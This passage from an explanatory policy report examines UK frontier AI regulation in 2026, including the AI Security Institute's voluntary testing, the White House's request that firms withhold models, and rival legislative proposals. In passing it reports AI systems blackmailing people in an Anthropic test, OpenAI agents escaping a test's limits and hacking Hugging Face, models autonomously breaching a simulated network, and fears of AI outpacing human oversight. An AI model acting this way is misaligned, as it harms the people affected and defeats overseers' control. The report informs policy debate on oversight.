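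Kendall's chatbot measures would not have replaced the frontier AI bill even if every regulation had been in force. They govern what a service shows its users or which users it admits, whereas the bill was about testing powerful models. A developer could comply with every chatbot rule and still refuse to let AISI examine its next model. The rules also don't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, however dangerous it is, because it is not an internet service.

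The offence on child abuse image generators comes nearest to regulating models themselves, because possession alone can be a crime. But it applies only to tools made or adapted for that purpose, and it gives no public body the right to test a general-purpose model. In October 2026, three months after Kendall left, the government proposed something closer to the original promise. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, largely at its own discretion.

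## Is the AI Security Institute enough without a law?

AISI needs a developer's consent to examine a model before release, and in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold that consent for a time.

### How AISI works

AISI is a team of civil servants, and a prime minister can move or close it without asking Parliament. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office when he abolished DSIT. He also promoted Narayan to minister for AI, with a seat at Cabinet and a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. A separate AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, reports to Burnham on wider policy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. Later that month the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding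 to guard against AI risks*.

AISI arranges with each company to test its models before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. Its staff look for dangerous abilities and try to get round the model's safeguards. In October they were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. Once a model is public, AISI can use it as any customer can, and it can download "open-weight" models, which developers publish for anyone to run. But it still needs the company's help for some of the most useful tests, such as testing a version with the safeguards switched off.

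AISI had that kind of help with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It reported on 1 December 2026 that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did it in five hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could do the same to a well-guarded company. But it does give ministers evidence about a serious risk, and that evidence comes from AISI rather than the company selling the product.

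AISI has limited power to act on such evidence. If its staff found that an unreleased model gave real help in making a biological weapon, they could tell the developer, which might strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. They could also warn ministers or publish their findings, but they could not order the company to wait. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release.

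### The White House's request

The cooperation that Mian had praised to the Lords in March faltered six months later. Reuters reported on 25 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for letting the US government go first: "Because they're American companies".

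Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had been working with the companies and Washington "to retain access" to unreleased models, but he did not mention the request.

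AISI lost access even though the UK had no frontier AI law at the time. Ministers can take some comfort from having recovered it through diplomacy within weeks. Avoiding legislation may keep the companies friendly, but it does not protect AISI's access when the American government tells them to stop providing it.

### What the critics want

The government's critics all think voluntary cooperation is too weak, but they are asking for quite different laws.

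In a PoliticsHome article in September 2025, Sarah Olney asked Kendall to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it the regulatory powers needed to deal with the most advanced systems. This was close to Labour's original promise. She cited a test by Anthropic in which most models, including its own Claude, were willing to blackmail people.

Chi Onwurah has focused on the government's reasons for waiting. In early 2025 she worried that ministers were deferring to Washington. On 4 September 2026 she wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also objected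 that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI.

The parliamentary committee that called for an AI bill that month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wanted a much wider law. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, had held ten evidence sessions. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends a dedicated bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and rules for other uses according to their risk. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action or recognises faces in public places. The committee also wants AI developers to carry more of the responsibility, because they can currently pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

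Such a law would look more like the EU's AI Act than the frontier AI bill. It would affect many organisations that have never trained a model, and it could pass in full without giving AISI the right to examine a model. If ministers reject it because of its cost or complexity, they still have not answered the case for a short law on a handful of developers.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, has the most detailed proposals for those developers. In October his committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its November report covers access to models and the power to stop a release. It also covers what companies do before release: how they contain models in their own laboratories, what evidence of safety they must produce, whether they must report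 incidents, and how the law protects whistleblowers. The committee suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Byrne also wants an international convention on AI safety, but as an addition to domestic law.

Others want to forbid superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that no country had a law specifically on superintelligence by October 2026, though there were proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. A ban would stop this line of development, whereas Olney and Byrne would let it continue under supervision. Some peers have instead asked for emergency powers to shut down a dangerous system, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

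Narayan responded to the superintelligence campaign by saying that Britain had in effect already banned it. He told an event at Labour's conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, but this is not a ban on developing the model. British copyright law also does not stop an American company from building superintelligence in the United States, and nobody's main worry was that it would be built in Britain.

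### The government's defence

Ministers have never ruled out legislation entirely. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He argued that a law achieves little unless the state has people who understand what they are regulating.

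He illustrated it with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they had little effect until the government appointed inspectors, at first only four. This history is a good argument for funding AISI but not for leaving it without powers, because an Act of Parliament created the inspectors' role and allowed them to enter mills without the owner's consent.

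A week after the speech, the government proposed some new powers. Its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October, was meant to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. It would then be subject to the inspection and testing powers wherever it was based, and could face sanctions if it refused.

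Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be narrower than the first bill's duty to submit models to AISI. It would apply only if a model were used in essential services and a minister chose to act, so a developer could release a new model that no one in government had seen.

Burnham put international agreement first when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), which he read from. Its staff believed, while stressing how uncertain they were, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham set out four principles, which Byrne transcribed:

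- people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories;
- AI should be a force for good, with the most powerful models in the hands of good actors.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to principles of this kind during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, in an agreement the government calls the Manchester Compact. Starting with an international agreement makes sense because, as Kendall also argued in her November essay, a British law alone cannot protect Britain from a dangerous model abroad. Only an agreement that includes the United States and China could reduce that danger at its source. Burnham also said that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed.

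But the plan is slow, and it depends on Washington. Butcher notes that Trump has argued American developers should largely police themselves. The principles would not bind any company until governments wrote them into law, so Britain would probably have to decide again at the end of the process whether to pass a frontier bill. Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

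### Would a law cost Britain the models?

On the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued more directly against a national law. He rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. According to Constantin's account, he said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He said no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. The Guardian reported that officials also feared AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

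The argument starts from where the developers are based. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds pointed to the concentration of frontier AI in the United States and China. Byrne's own committee accepts that most of the companies are based outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

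Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about the law. The Online Safety Act already binds foreign companies that serve British users. A frontier AI law could similarly require companies to have a model tested by AISI before offering it in Britain.

Such a condition could not govern how a company trains a model in California or uses it internally. How much AISI learned, and when, would depend on how companies responded. If they launched everywhere on the same day, a British test would come before the worldwide release and could benefit everybody. But if they launched elsewhere first, AISI would be testing a model that the rest of the world was already using.

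Much therefore depends on whether companies would hold models back, and they sometimes do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She takes this as evidence that regulation is already reducing Britain's access. The EU's stricter rules and higher figure support her view. But 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in Britain even though it had no frontier AI law, so other factors must account for much of the delay, and about nine in ten releases reached the EU on time.

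The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of Reynolds's prediction. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and it provides for the European Commission to evaluate models itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice on how to comply, while Meta refused. This doesn't look like a general withdrawal. But the EU is a far larger market than Britain, and a company that accepts its rules might not do the same for the UK alone. The Act also doesn't make developers wait for a government laboratory to examine each model before release, which is the duty Reynolds was rejecting.

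American state laws are a less useful guide. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic supported it, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Several of the leading companies are based in California and could hardly refuse to deal with the state, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would treat a smaller foreign market. Neither law requires outside testing before release, though both suggest that the companies can tolerate compulsory disclosure.

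Britain has some bargaining power of its own. Narayan boasted in his October speech of standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably over Grok, and having the British position upheld. But that dispute was about one image-editing feature, and delaying a whole model while officials examine it would burden a developer much more.

Losing access to models would hurt Britain too, which critics of the delay tend to overlook. In two pilot programmes, government teams used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. If attackers had the newest models and British defenders had to wait months for them, a law meant to improve security could temporarily make it worse. A sensible bill would need a short deadline for AISI's tests and a way for defenders to get models early.

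The officials' fear about AISI's own access is harder to judge. Companies may well speak more freely to a laboratory that helps them fix problems than to one whose findings could lead to a penalty. A law could leave enforcement to a separate body, but that would not reassure a company that expected AISI to pass on its findings. But the September interruption showed that AISI can lose its present access at Washington's request. A legal duty would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between the White House and British law, and they might have postponed their British launches. That would have left AISI no better off, though it would have given the companies a commercial reason to press for a quick settlement.

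Reynolds therefore has a serious case against requiring a test of every frontier model before release, at least if Britain does it alone. His case against the rest of what Byrne and Olney want is much weaker. A duty to report serious incidents need not delay any launch, and legal protection for whistleblowers would not either. Parliament could also write AISI's existence and purpose into law, as Kyle promised in July 2024, without imposing any duties on developers. Such a law would not give AISI access to a laboratory that refused it, but it would give no company a reason to withhold a model, and a future prime minister would need Parliament's consent to close the institute.
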